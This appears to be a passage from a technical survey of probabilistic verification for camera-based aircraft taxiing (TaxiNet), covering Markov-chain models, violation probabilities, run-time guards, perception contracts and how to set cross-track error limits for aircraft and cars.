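The aircraft then moves according to fixed rules. If it is pointing straight and turns, it shifts one position to that side and ends up pointing that way. If it is already pointing to one side and goes straight, it shifts one more position. If it turns back, it straightens without shifting. If it turns further to the side it is pointing to, its heading exceeds the 35° limit. A shift outwards from a far position takes it more than 8 m from the line and off the taxiway.

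Boeing supplied the two limits, which Păsăreanu and colleagues wrote as the queries P=? [F (|p| > 8 m)] and P=? [F (|θ| > 35°)]. Neither query contains a probability bound, so the study reports probabilities but does not determine whether the system meets a requirement.

### The first three steps by hand

The model checker PRISM did the calculation for the study, but the first steps need only a pocket calculator. The aircraft starts at the centre, pointing straight. The model treats the errors in position and heading as independent, so one can multiply their probabilities. Each line below adds up the pairs of estimates that lead to the same action:

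- Turn right: 0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × (0.304 + 0.675) = 0.2658.
- Turn left: 0.842 × 0.021 + 0.148 × (0.675 + 0.021) = 0.1207.
- Go straight: 0.842 × 0.675 + 0.010 × 0.021 + 0.148 × 0.304 = 0.6136.

The correct action in the first step is to go straight, but there is a 39% chance that the aircraft turns instead. The turn leaves it either near right and pointing right, or near left and pointing left.

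A heading violation in the second step requires another turn the same way. Near right and pointing right, the aircraft turns right again with probability

0.339 × 0.107 + 0.001 × (0.107 + 0.377) = 0.03676.

On the left, the corresponding probability is only 0.001 × 0.043 = 0.000043. The probability of a heading violation within two steps is therefore

0.2658 × 0.03676 + 0.1207 × 0.000043 = 0.00977, or about 0.98%.

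To leave the taxiway, the aircraft needs at least three steps: a turn and then two outward shifts. On the right-hand side, it goes straight in the second step with probability

0.339 × 0.377 + 0.660 × 0.107 + 0.001 × 0.516 = 0.1989,

which takes it to the far right, still pointing right. It goes straight again in the third step with probability

0.240 × 0.377 + 0.760 × 0.107 = 0.1718.

The route to the right has a probability of 0.2658 × 0.1989 × 0.1718 = 0.00908. The route to the left adds 0.1207 × 0.0279 × 0.0164 = 0.00006. The total is 0.00914, or about 0.91%.

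One can check the arithmetic by following every other possibility as well, because the probabilities after each step must add up to one. Apart from rounding, they do:

| State | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | 0.6136 | 0.3764 | 0.2310 |
| Centre, pointing left or right | 0 | 0 | 0.1598 |
| Near left | 0.1207 | 0.1914 | 0.1680 |
| Near right | 0.2658 | 0.3662 | 0.3119 |
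| Far left | 0 | 0.0034 | 0.0070 |
| Far right | 0 | 0.0529 | 0.0960 |
| Heading violation | 0 | 0.0098 | 0.0171 |
| Lateral violation | 0 | 0 | 0.0091 |

The calculation also shows which errors matter. Păsăreanu and colleagues remark that the network does not confuse the left of the line with the right, which is nearly correct, since it did so on only eight images. It confused headings more often, classifying 211 of 1,972 images as pointing left when the aircraft was pointing right. This error, the 0.107 in the table, accounts for almost all of the 0.98% probability of a heading violation within two steps. If the network had classified those 211 images correctly, the probability would fall to about 0.01%. Its most common heading error, mistaking a straight heading for a left one, is dangerous only in combination with a second error.

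Either violation ends the run in this model. The probability of a lateral violation therefore leaves out aircraft that first turn too far and then roll off the taxiway, and a controller that caused more heading violations could lower it. The safer query gives the probability of either violation, P=? [F (|p| > 8 m ∨ |θ| > 35°)], where ∨ means "or". Within three steps, this probability is 0.0171 + 0.0091 = 0.0262 from the rounded table, or about 2.6%. The controller would therefore fail a requirement of at most 2% within three steps that covered both kinds of violation, although it would meet the same limit for either kind alone.

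### Rejecting doubtful images

The study also tested a run-time guard, a check that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. A program used a separate set of 5,554 images to search for patterns of activity in the network's last layers that occurred only when an estimate was off by more than 1 m or 5°. One such pattern covered 755 images. The guard looks for these patterns each time the network processes an image. If it finds one, the system discards the image and takes another. After ten rejections in a row, the system aborts and hands over to a fail-safe mechanism such as the pilot.

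Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed the guard. Accuracy on those images was 65.8% for position and 76% for heading, up from 62.4% and 70.0% on the full set. These gains are modest, but the computed violation probabilities fall by more than half. With the probabilities that Păsăreanu and colleagues report for the guarded system, the same calculation gives a 0.43% chance of a heading violation within two steps, down from 0.98%, and a 0.40% chance of a lateral violation within three, down from 0.91%. The guard happens to remove many of the images behind the most dangerous mistake, mistaking a right heading for a left one, and the probability of that error drops from 0.107 to 0.048.

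A system could avoid every violation by never moving, so a third query, P=? [F (v = 0 ∧ i = M)], computes the probability that the guarded system aborts. In this formula, v = 0 means that the latest image failed the check, i counts the failures in a row, and M is the limit of ten. Each image fails with probability 0.179, so the probability of ten failures in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million at each control step.

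That figure depends on two assumptions that favour the guard. The model treats each new image as an independent draw, but an image taken a moment later from the same spot in the same light will probably fail for the same reason, which would make aborts far more frequent. The model also assumes that the aircraft stays in place while the system takes new images, whereas a real aircraft would keep rolling without a fresh estimate.

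### Why the horizon belongs in the specification

The two TaxiNet queries use "eventually" without a step limit, but the published probabilities are for a limited number of steps because the limit is in the model. A counter starts at 1, and the aircraft moves only while the counter is below a constant N, so N = 4 allows three control steps. Anyone who reads the formulas without the program code would think they describe an unlimited run.

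Continuing the hand calculation for the system without the guard shows how much depends on N:

| Control steps | Heading violation | Lateral violation | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7% | 0.9% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.9% | 17.5% |
| 20 | 18.8% | 15.7% | 34.5% |
| 30 | 26.1% | 21.8% | 47.9% |
| 100 | 48.8% | 40.8% | 89.6% |
| No limit | 54.5% | 45.5% | 100% |

The 100% in the last row follows from a general property of finite chains. If the chain can reach an error from every state, there is some number of steps n and some probability ε above zero such that, from any state, an error occurs within n steps with a probability of at least ε. The probability of avoiding an error through m consecutive stretches of n steps is therefore at most (1 − ε)^m, which approaches zero as m grows, however small ε is.

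A requirement with no time limit, P≤q [F error], therefore fails for every chain of this kind and every q below one, so it cannot show whether a change has made the system safer. In the TaxiNet model, the guard raises the average time before a violation from about 46 control steps to about 87, but the probability of an eventual violation is 100% in both versions, except for the few guarded runs that abort. The separate figures of 54.5% and 45.5% show only which kind of violation tends to come first, not how risky the system is.

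For other systems, "eventually" is the right operator. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, study a car that brakes for a stationary obstacle and must always stay more than 5 m away from it. Every run ends with the car stopped or in a collision, so the probability of a violation is informative even without a step limit. A taxi specification can also have a natural end: P≤q [¬parked U error] counts only violations that occur before the aircraft parks, provided that the model includes a parked state and the aircraft reaches it. Otherwise the formula needs a step limit, as in P≤q [F≤k error].

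The step bound in a PRISM formula counts transitions, and each control step of the TaxiNet model consists of five: the guard, the position estimate, the heading estimate, the controller's choice and the aircraft's motion. A bound of three control steps is therefore written F≤15, because F≤3 would cover only transitions that occur before the aircraft first moves.

Păsăreanu and colleagues justify a short horizon on the grounds that a separate planning layer divides the route into waypoints and TaxiNet steers only from one waypoint to the next. A short horizon gives the risk for one leg, but a taxi run has many legs and the risks accumulate. If each leg took three control steps and began at the centre with a straight heading, the probability of at least one violation over 20 legs would be 1 − (1 − 0.0263)²⁰, or about 41%.

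In practice, an aircraft does not start each stretch of a route perfectly placed. Watson and colleagues therefore look for a condition on the starting state that also holds at the end of the stretch if no error has occurred. If the probability of an error in a stretch that starts under this condition is at most ε, the probability of an error over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. For stretches of 20 control steps in bright light, they find such a condition with ε = 0.01, which gives a bound of about 10% for ten stretches and 63% for a hundred. The bound is not tight, so the true probability may be lower, but the rule also covers routes whose length is not known in advance.

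The starting state also affects the probability over a fixed horizon. In the same study, the worst-case probability of leaving the taxiway within 40 steps in bright light rises from 3.0% to 21.5% if the aircraft very probably starts at the far right instead of centred and straight. A PCTL formula is true or false of a particular state, so a specification without a starting state is incomplete.

### From the model to an aircraft

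PRISM calculates lateral-violation probabilities exactly for the model, including every possible run, however unlikely. Each calculation takes less than a tenth of a second for N = 30. Whether 0.91% is a useful estimate for an actual aircraft depends on how the model represents time, motion and error.

The model doesn't specify a speed or the duration of a step, so three steps cannot be converted into seconds or metres. At 5 m/s and the largest permitted heading of 35°, an aircraft moves sideways at 2.9 m/s and takes about 2.8 seconds to get from the line to 8 m away, so each of the three steps would last at least about 0.9 seconds. A camera that delivers several images per second would give the controller several chances to correct a wrong estimate in that time.

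Corrections help only if the errors change from image to image. The chain draws a new error at every step, regardless of the last one, but a shadow or a worn centreline can mislead the network for many images in a row. The earlier example of the 3 m error showed how much this matters, but a confusion matrix contains only the number of errors of each kind, not their order. Lighting raises the same problem on a larger scale. Watson and colleagues obtain 30.7% over 40 steps by assuming that each image may be bright or dark at random, so the figure doesn't apply to a day that is consistently bright or consistently dark.

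The 2023 model, extended to 40 steps, gives a probability of about 59% from a perfect start, nearly twice that 30.7%, although both studies use Boeing's images and the same limits. The most likely reason is that the 2023 model makes the simplification of treating errors in position and heading as independent, whereas the later model counts them together, as pairs. Păsăreanu and colleagues mention in a footnote that counting pairs would be more precise.

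Grouping the states also causes an error. An aircraft 1.7 m to the right of the line and one 4.7 m to the right are both "near right" and share one set of probabilities, even if the network does much better on one than on the other. Cleaveland and colleagues measured this effect in their braking example with an invented obstacle detector whose accuracy they knew at every distance. A model with one detection probability per distance band gave a range for the car's safety, but the range included the value found by simulation only when the bands were narrowest. The probability calculated in the 2023 study is not guaranteed to be an upper limit on the real one, although the study calls its replacement for the camera and network conservative because the replacement allows for every possible estimate.

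The probabilities are estimated from a finite number of images, and Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for up to three control steps. They also assume that the images are representative and that conditions do not change. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) make the second assumption explicit in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* by attaching to each guarantee a probability that the model still fits the new environment.

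The model is more reliable for comparing two versions of the same system, because many of its simplifications affect both alike. Such comparisons can show that a guard helps, or that one type of misclassification deserves more training images than another. Boeing used the model this way. According to Păsăreanu and colleagues, the company was more interested in the trends than in the exact probabilities, and was using the confusion matrices to guide retraining of the network.

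## Which quantity to bound

The cross-track error depends on which point on the aircraft it is measured from, but Păsăreanu and colleagues describe it only as the plane's distance from the centreline.

### The point on the vehicle

Let p be the cross-track error of the midpoint between the main wheels, and θ the heading error. A point that lies a metres ahead of this midpoint and b metres to its right then has a cross-track error of

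p + a sin θ + b cos θ.

An invented airliner has its nose wheel 16 m ahead of the main wheels. The outer edges of its main tyres are 3.5 m to either side of the midpoint, and its wingtips, level with the main wheels, are 18 m to either side. With the midpoint 1 m to the right of the line, the formula gives:

| Cross-track error (m) | Pointing 5° left | Straight | Pointing 5° right |
|---|---|---|---|
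| Nose wheel | −0.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| Midpoint of main wheels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Outer edge of right tyre | 4.49 | 4.50 | 4.49 |
| Right wingtip | 18.93 | 19.00 | 18.93 |

If Boeing's 1.5 m limit applies to the midpoint, the aircraft passes in all three cases. If it applies to the nose wheel, the aircraft fails when it points to the right. The aircraft always fails if the limit applies to the tyre edge or the wingtip, which only means that those points need their own limits.

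On bends, the difference arises even without heading errors. If the nose wheel exactly follows a painted curve with a radius of 50 m, the midpoint of the main wheels is √(50² − 16²) = 47.4 m from the centre of the turn, or 2.6 m inside the line. Steering one reference point perfectly therefore violates a 1.5 m limit on the other. Fremont and colleagues tested TaxiNet on a straight runway, where this effect does not arise.

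The equations of motion also assume a reference point. Katz and colleagues' rule, p ← p + vΔt sin θ, describes the motion of the middle of the rear axle. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues model a lane-keeping car by the centre of its front axle. That point moves in the direction of the front wheels, so their rule uses the sine of θ plus the steering angle. If a car is pointing straight along its lane at 5 m/s with its wheels turned 10°, a one-second step moves the front axle 0.87 m sideways and the rear axle not at all. An engineer who applies a limit meant for one axle to a model of the other will get wrong verdicts.

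Converting a position estimate from one point on the aircraft to another requires the heading. If the estimate gives the position of a camera above an airliner's nose wheel, a heading error of 7.86°, TaxiNet's average, shifts the calculated position of the main wheels by about 2.2 m.

For cars, a rule can be much weaker than it looks, depending on which point on the car it uses. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) counts a car as out of its lane when its cross-track error reaches half the lane width. If that error is measured at the middle of the car, half the car is already in the next lane by then.

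### True position and estimated position

TaxiNet's outputs are scaled to lie within 8 m and 35°, so they never indicate that the aircraft has left the taxiway. If p̂ is the estimated cross-track error, the formula G(|p̂| ≤ 8) is true of every run, including one in which the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The requirement therefore has to bound the true position, but the people who train the network need a condition on its estimates that guarantees the requirement is met.

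The 2023 paper on assumption generation by Păsăreanu and colleagues finds such a condition by eliminating the estimates that can lead to an error state. The coarsest version has three positions, with boundaries 2.7 m from the line, and three headings. The nine possible estimates lead to only three commands. The algorithm works backwards from the error state and may forbid estimates but not movements, because the perception system can only observe where the aircraft is. For each true state that the aircraft can reach from the centre, this leaves the following:

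| True position and heading | Harmless commands | Harmless estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | all three | 9 of 9 |
| Centre, pointing left | turn right, go straight | 6 of 9 |
| Centre, pointing right | turn left, go straight | 6 of 9 |
| Left, straight | turn right, go straight | 6 of 9 |
| Right, straight | turn left, go straight | 6 of 9 |
| Left, pointing left | turn right | 3 of 9 |
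| Right, pointing right | turn left | 3 of 9 |

Each row is a specification that developers can test on single labelled images. The results can differ greatly from ordinary accuracy. With the paper's error rates, and assuming that errors in position and heading are independent, TaxiNet gets both right for about 31% of images in each of the last two rows. But its estimate is harmless for 97% of images when the aircraft is on the left pointing left, and for only 74% when it is on the right pointing right. Boeing was using these specifications to work out requirements for the network.

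A monitor on board does not know the true state, so it cannot use this table. The paper therefore derives a second condition that refers only to the sequence of estimates. The monitor for this condition has seven states for the coarse model and 301 for a model with 101 positions, which took 82 seconds to compute on a laptop. In all seven published cases, the number of monitor states equals the number of true states that the aircraft can reach, which is three times the number of positions, minus two. The numbers match because the monitor can work out the true state by dead reckoning, adding up past movements from the known starting state. This works because each estimate determines the command, and each command moves the modelled aircraft in exactly one way. A real aircraft skids, rolls over slopes and responds unevenly to steering, so the calculated position would drift away from the true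 one.

Dead reckoning also requires a known starting position and heading. If the aircraft might start either on the left pointing left or on the right pointing right, it must turn right in the first case and left in the second, so no estimate is harmless in both. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that a condition that refers to fewer quantities is never more permissive, and note that there may be no condition on the estimates alone that guarantees safety.

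PRISM verified that a probabilistic model of TaxiNet with the monitor added never violates the two limits. The probability that the monitor intervenes approaches one as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. In this model, the monitor blocks exactly the estimates that would cause a violation at the next step, so it replaces every violation with an emergency stop but doesn't make failures rarer.

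### Perception contracts

Researchers at the University of Illinois developed a similar idea for continuous positions. A perception contract assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of permitted estimates. As Miao and colleagues define it, the contract must meet two conditions:

- Correctness: from any state in a chosen safe set R, every permitted estimate leads the controller to a command that keeps the vehicle in R.
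- Conformance: in every environment covered, the network's estimate for a state x in R belongs to M(x).

The table above is a small contract of this kind. Its seven states form R, and it meets the first condition. TaxiNet fails the second because about a quarter of its estimates are harmful when the aircraft is on the right and pointing right. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), which applies contracts to automatic landing, likewise calls generated assumptions analogous to contracts. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) uses a similar "virtual sensor", a learned estimator whose error bound holds only near the training data.

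Hsieh and colleagues build a contract from data as well as the safety requirement. They fit simple linear functions to the network's outputs to get the centre of each permitted set, then enlarge the set as far as safety allows. They check correctness with a program-analysis tool. They cannot prove conformance, because nobody has an exact model of how light, road surface and camera produce an image, so they measure how often the network's estimates fall inside the sets. In some conditions, more than 90% did. In other parts of the state space the match was poor, because the requirement had to be preserved at every step, which left little room for error.

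That percentage is hard to interpret because a 90% match could mean that one estimate in ten is harmful, or that the contract rules out many estimates from which the vehicle would recover. Watson and colleagues similarly object that contracts guarantee safety if the network meets them but cannot quantify safety if it does not. Quantifying safety in that case requires the probabilities in a Markov chain.

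Contracts also start from the true state, which is unknown during operation. Reversing a contract gives all the true states that could have produced a given estimate. If TaxiNet's position estimate can be wrong by up to 3 m, an estimate of zero means the aircraft could be anywhere from 3 m left to 3 m right of the line. A monitor can then confirm that the aircraft is within 8 m of the line, but it could not confirm the 1.5 m limit from any estimate.

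*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) learns this reverse mapping from data. Miao and colleagues use such a mapping to correct a car's state estimates while it drives. They trained a network on 5,000 pairs of true and estimated states to output a set of possible true states, and the controller acts on the riskiest state in that set. They tested the method in 54 simulated scenarios, which combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. All 54 were safe when the controller used the true states. With the real perception system, only the nine in clear weather were safe, and in the other 45 the car left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, and the car took 2.8% longer to finish on average.

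The paper proves that the correction always works if the set always contains the true state. On test data, the set contained the true state for 91.2% of estimates. In all 12 scenarios that stayed unsafe, the true state had been outside the set at some point. Because the condition does not always hold, the proof is useful mainly for explaining failures.

### Heading and speed

A limit on position alone would express "stay on the taxiway". Boeing also asked for a limit of 35° on the heading error, because an aircraft pointing further away from the line is difficult to manoeuvre. Even at its largest steering angle φ, an aircraft follows a circle of radius R = L/tan φ, where L is the distance between the nose and main wheels. It therefore moves a further R(1 − cos θ) away from the line while it turns from an outward heading θ back to parallel.

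If the invented airliner can steer its nose wheel by 20°, its turning radius R is 44 m, and it moves 8.0 m sideways while recovering from a heading of 35°. When it is 1 m from the line and pointing 35° away from it, it can therefore satisfy both limits even though no steering command can keep it within 8 m. A small aircraft with 5 m between its wheels needs only 2.5 m to recover. To exclude states from which recovery is impossible, the specification would have to combine the variables, for example as p + R(1 − cos θ) ≤ 8 for an aircraft pointing to the right. Control engineers call a set of safe states control invariant if, from each state, some command keeps the vehicle in the set. Two separate limits are easier to read but only approximate such a set.

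The radius does not depend on speed in this simple model, but a faster aircraft travels farther before the steering responds. In a one-second delay, an aircraft pointing 35° away from the line moves 2.9 m sideways at 5 m/s and 5.7 m at 10 m/s. The closed-loop model of Păsăreanu and colleagues does not include speed, so it cannot show whether taxiing more slowly would prevent violations.

Omitting speed can also undermine a proof. Miao and colleagues pick the riskiest state using a score that depends on heading, position in the lane and distance to the vehicle ahead, but not on speed. Their proof requires that any command that keeps one state safe also works for every state with an equal or lower score. This fails for two cars that are 15 m behind a stationary vehicle and differ only in speed. They have the same score, but braking at 5 m/s² stops a car doing 10 m/s in 10 m, while a car doing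 20 m/s needs 40 m and crashes. The car in the experiments normally held a set speed, so the problem may seldom have mattered there.

### Separate tables for position and heading

Each added variable multiplies the number of states. The 2023 Markov chain has 15 states, so a complete table of true against estimated states would have 15 × 15 = 225 entries. Treating the errors in position and heading as independent replaces this table with two smaller ones, one with 25 entries and one with nine.

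The later counts by Watson and colleagues show that the network's position and heading errors are not independent. If they were, the accuracy of the heading estimate would depend only on the true heading. The counts include bright images in which the aircraft pointed straight and the network estimated a central position. The heading estimate was right for 93% of these images (964 of 1,038) when the aircraft was in the centre, but for only 52% (45 of 87) when it was near left and the position estimate was therefore wrong.

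Assuming that the network's position and heading estimates are independent can overstate or understate the risk of a harmful command. In the coarse model of the assumption-generation paper, an aircraft on the right pointing right must turn left. It fails to do so if the network estimates a left heading, which happens with probability 0.107, or if it estimates both a central position and a straight heading. Separate tables give probabilities of 0.398 for the central position and 0.377 for the straight heading, but they do not show how often the two coincide. If the estimates are independent, they coincide with probability 0.398 × 0.377 = 0.150, and the chance of a harmful command is 0.107 + 0.150, or 25.7%. The tables are consistent with any chance from 10.7%, if the two never coincide, to 48.4%, if they coincide as often as possible.

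### What grouping hides

The central position class in the 2023 chain extends 1.6 m to either side of the line, so Boeing's 1.5 m limit falls inside it. An aircraft on the line and one 1.55 m away are in the same state, although only the second violates the limit. A model can be used to check a threshold only if the threshold is at a class boundary, as the 8 m limit is.

The chain also leaves out movement within a class. It counts any heading up to about 11.7° as straight, and in the chain an aircraft that is pointing straight and goes straight never changes position. At 5 m/s, a real aircraft pointing 10° to the right moves 0.87 m sideways every second and would get from the line to the 8 m limit in 9.2 seconds. Its heading would count as straight throughout, so even a perfect heading classifier would give no warning. The controller would have to detect the change of position, but TaxiNet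 estimates a central position for 34% of images taken near the line on its right side.

Grouping can also break the Markov property, the condition that the next state depends only on the present one. Suppose an aircraft drifts steadily to the right by 0.8 m per step and has just entered the near-right class at 1.6 m. It spends four steps in that class and four in the far-right class, and passes the 8 m limit after exactly eight. Someone who counts transitions in recordings of such drifts will find that the aircraft leaves its class in one step out of four, and will enter a probability of 0.25 in the chain. The chain then gives these results:

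| Steps since entering near right | Chain: probability of having passed 8 m | Actual drift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 0% |
| 4 | 26% | 0% |
| 8 | 63% | 100% |

The chain overstates the risk at first and understates it later. Its average time to the limit, eight steps, is correct, so comparing averages would not reveal the error. The next class depends on how long the aircraft has been in its present class, as well as on the class itself. Grouping is harmless if all positions in a class have the same probabilities of moving to each of the other classes. If those probabilities differ, one can add the missing information to the state, in this case the number of steps since entry, or make the classes narrower.

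Narrower classes need more computing time and, above all, more data. In the assumption-generation paper, increasing the number of positions from three to 101 enlarged the model of controller and motion from 99 states to 92,709, which a laptop could still handle. But Boeing's 11,108 images, an average of 740 for each of the 15 states in the Markov chain, would average only 37 per state with 303 states. The rules of motion also have to change, because a turn that moves the aircraft by one class moves it 5.3 m with three classes and 16 cm with 101.

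Classes need not be equally wide. *Assuring Safety of Vision-Based Swarm Formation Control* (Hsieh, Koh and colleagues, 2022) studies robots that keep formation by camera. It uses cells based on the logarithm of distance, because the position estimates get worse as the robots move apart. For a taxiing aircraft, one could use narrow classes near the limit, where a small movement changes the verdict, and wide ones elsewhere.

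Whether a coarse grid is adequate depends on the requirement. *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues, 2026) divides a motorway into cells and describes cars by the cells they occupy. Its logic can express that another car is always in the cell ahead, which is useful for planning overtaking manoeuvres. It cannot express that a car is half a metre from the lane marking unless the cells are that small. The paper remarks that grids often lead to cautious results. This is true if the model allows every movement between cells that a real vehicle could make. The TaxiNet chain does not allow them all, since it rules out sideways drift at small heading angles.

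### Systems without a position estimate

Some neural networks map camera images directly to steering commands and never output a position, but a requirement can still bound the true position. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, study a landing controller of this type and state its requirements in physical terms, for example that the aircraft never passes the end of a 3,000 m runway. To connect these requirements to the network, they use the camera's geometry to calculate where the runway's edges appear in the image for any aircraft position and pitch angle. They write this calculation as a second neural network and attach it to the front of the controller, so the combined network maps aircraft states to commands. They then divide the possible states into small regions, calculate which commands are safe in each, and use a verification program to check that the network produces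 only those commands.

The drawback is that the camera model draws two runway edges in black and white, without shadows, rain or worn paint, so it leaves out several conditions that caused TaxiNet to fail.

Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, propose replacing the physical variables in the formula with image embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained network computes from an image, and similar scenes usually get similar lists. The user supplies reference images of a situation, such as a robot gripper holding nothing. The predicate is true if the current embedding is within a threshold distance ε of the nearest reference embedding, and its robustness is ε minus the actual distance. "Always", "eventually" and "until" then work as usual. In one example, ε is 0.409 and the distances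 at four successive moments are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. "Always not holding" fails at the fourth moment, when the gripper has grasped an object.

The monitor's accuracy depends on the threshold ε, which the paper sets from recordings in which the true answer is known. One method picks the value that best balances missed detections and false alarms, and another, conformal prediction, limits the missed detections. Conformal prediction takes the largest distance at which the situation was present in each recording and sorts these values. With 19 recordings and a permitted miss rate of 10%, ε is the 18th smallest value. In a new run of the same kind, the monitor has at least a 90% probability of recognising the situation every time it is present.

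A generous threshold protects against the dangerous mistake only if the predicate describes the danger. For "close to the taxiway edge", it causes extra alarms, but for "near the centreline", it makes the monitor accept images taken far from the line.

Kapoor and colleagues tested the logic on a simulated vehicle that moves in a plane, on simulated robot arms and on recordings of real ones, but not on road vehicles or aircraft. For the simulated vehicle, the monitor's output matched the true state in more than 96% of cases. The monitor missed 17% of the moments when the vehicle was at a goal (a recall of 0.83), and 13% of its reports of arrival were false (a precision of 0.87). If matches were counted step by step, these rates imply that the vehicle was at the goal for at most about one step in seven, so a monitor that never reported arrival would have been right at least 86% of the time.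 The conformal threshold raised recall to 0.93 and lowered precision to 0.79. On five recordings of real robot arms, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.81, compared with 0.39 for a small vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-2B. The monitor got the order of the subtasks right in four of the five.

The main objection is that the numbers lose their physical meaning, and Kapoor and colleagues concede that people cannot yet fully interpret the predicates. A regulator can compare 1.5 m with the width of a taxiway, but an embedding distance of 0.409 does not correspond to any number of metres. That distance also changes if someone replaces the network that computes the embeddings. A dark picture taken on the centreline may be farther, in embedding distance, from a bright reference picture of the centreline than a bright picture taken 5 m away is.

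The method may still be useful for situations that are hard to describe with state variables, such as whether a gripper is holding an object. It saves little specification work for "stay on the taxiway", because setting the threshold requires recorded images marked as on or off the taxiway. To mark them, someone must first choose a point on the aircraft and a limit in metres.

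## How far from the line is too far

Published limits on cross-track error for an aircraft using a camera to taxi along a painted line range from 1 m to 10 m. Boeing set limits of 1.5 m and 8 m, and Katz and colleagues used the runway edge, at 10 m. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024), which presents a toolbox for checking neural networks by sampling, required the aircraft to be within 1 m of the line after taxiing 100 m, with a probability of at least 90%. *GUARDIAN* (2026) also used 10 m, for a filter that overrides steering commands when someone has tampered with the camera images.

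| Study | Requirement | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues | within 1 m after 100 m, with 90% probability | convergence |
| Fremont and colleagues | within 1.5 m at all times | tracking quality |
| Păsăreanu and colleagues | within 8 m at all times | staying on the taxiway |
| Katz and colleagues | within 10 m at all times, and guided to the centre | staying on the runway, convergence |
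| *GUARDIAN* | within 10 m at all times | staying on the runway |

None of these requirements can replace the others. An aircraft that weaves from one runway edge to the other satisfies the 10 m limit. One that rolls onto the grass after 50 m and is back near the line at 100 m satisfies the 1 m requirement. The 1.5 m limit rules out both, but every run that starts 2 m from the line also violates it, however well the aircraft recovers.

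Only one of the two convergence requirements contains a distance. Katz and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verification program calculated the range of possible steering angles, and they used these ranges to work out which cells the aircraft could reach next. For an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10°, the set of reachable cells shrank to a small region near the centre and stopped changing after 16 seconds, or 80 m at 5 m/s. The requirement doesn't define "the centre", so the calculation shows where the aircraft ends up but not whether that is close enough.

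Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues used the same runway, speed and steering rule, started the aircraft 5 m from the line and pointing 10° off it, and added random noise to every pixel. Their aircraft failed the 1 m requirement. The two results are compatible because Katz and colleagues' proof covers only images that a particular generative network can produce, without added noise.

### The room between the wheels and the edge

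A limit for physical safety can be derived from the width of the pavement. Suppose a taxiway is W wide and the outer edges of an aircraft's main wheels are g apart. When the midpoint between the wheels is on the centreline, each outer edge is (W − g)/2 from the side of the pavement. The largest cross-track error that keeps the wheels on the pavement is therefore

(W − g)/2.

A Boeing 747 has an outer gear width of 41.33 ft. On a taxiway 75 ft wide, this leaves (75 − 41.33)/2 = 16.8 ft, or 5.1 m, on each side. An 8 m limit is too loose for that aircraft, because its outer wheels could be 2.9 m past the edge without violating the specification. On the same taxiway, 8 m is safe only for aircraft with an outer gear width of up to 6.9 m. Păsăreanu and colleagues say their limit comes from taxiway dimensions, but they don't give the width of the taxiway or the aircraft, so a reader cannot tell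 where else the limit would apply.

The 10 m limit is half the width of the modelled runway, which is what the formula gives for an aircraft with zero width. If the outer wheels are 4 m apart, the limit should be 8 m.

Even the correct result is an upper limit, because it allows a wheel to run exactly along the edge and assumes straight pavement and an aircraft parallel to the line. Boeing's 1.5 m limit is much stricter than needed to keep the wheels on the pavement. A 747 that strays 2 m from the line has tracked it badly, but its wheels are still more than 3 m from the pavement's edge.

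### Lanes, bends and headings

Cars have much less room. In *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*, Reid, Houts and colleagues (2019) calculated for Ford how accurately a car must estimate its own position (localization) to be sure that it is in its lane. Their largest ordinary passenger vehicle is 2.1 m wide and 5.8 m long. In a straight freeway lane 3.6 m wide, it has (3.6 − 2.1)/2 = 0.75 m of room on each side.

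On a bend there is less, because the lane is curved and the vehicle is not. The vehicle's middle comes close to the inside of the bend while its corners come close to the outside. If the lane has width w and its centreline has radius r, the widest rectangle of length y that fits into it has a width of

x = √((r + w/2)² − (y/2)²) − (r − w/2).

The rectangle has to be longer than the vehicle because the position along the road is uncertain too. Reid and colleagues allow an error of 1.5 m forwards or backwards on freeways, so the rectangle's length y is 5.8 + 2 × 1.5 = 8.8 m. For a radius of 150 m, its width x is then 3.54 m, which leaves (3.54 − 2.1)/2 = 0.72 m on either side of the vehicle. For local streets, they consider a 3 m lane with a radius of 20 m and require the same accuracy along the road as across it. The bend reduces the room on either side from 0.45 m, as on a straight street,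 to 0.33 m.

Heading errors use up more of the room, since a small rotation moves the ends of the vehicle sideways. The condition that Reid and colleagues use is

e + (e_long + e_vert + l/2) × δ ≤ limit,

where e, e_long and e_vert are the largest errors sideways, along the road and in height, l is the vehicle's length and δ is the largest angular error in radians. The height matters because the condition also covers roll, a sideways tilt. For freeways they choose δ = 1.5°, which uses up (1.40 + 1.30 + 2.90) × 0.026 = 0.15 m. For local streets they choose 0.5°, which uses up 0.04 m.

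| Room to either side (m) | Freeway | Local street |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lane | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| After allowing for the bend | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| After allowing for angular errors | 0.57 | 0.29 |

The published limits, in the last row, depend on more than road and vehicle dimensions. If Reid and colleagues had allowed an angular error of 3° on freeways, the limit would have been about 0.43 m instead of 0.57 m. They also excluded the narrowest residential lanes, which are 2.7 m wide, as exceptional. The limits vary by vehicle too. On freeways, the limit is 0.72 m for a mid-size car and 0.40 m for a six-wheeled pickup truck.

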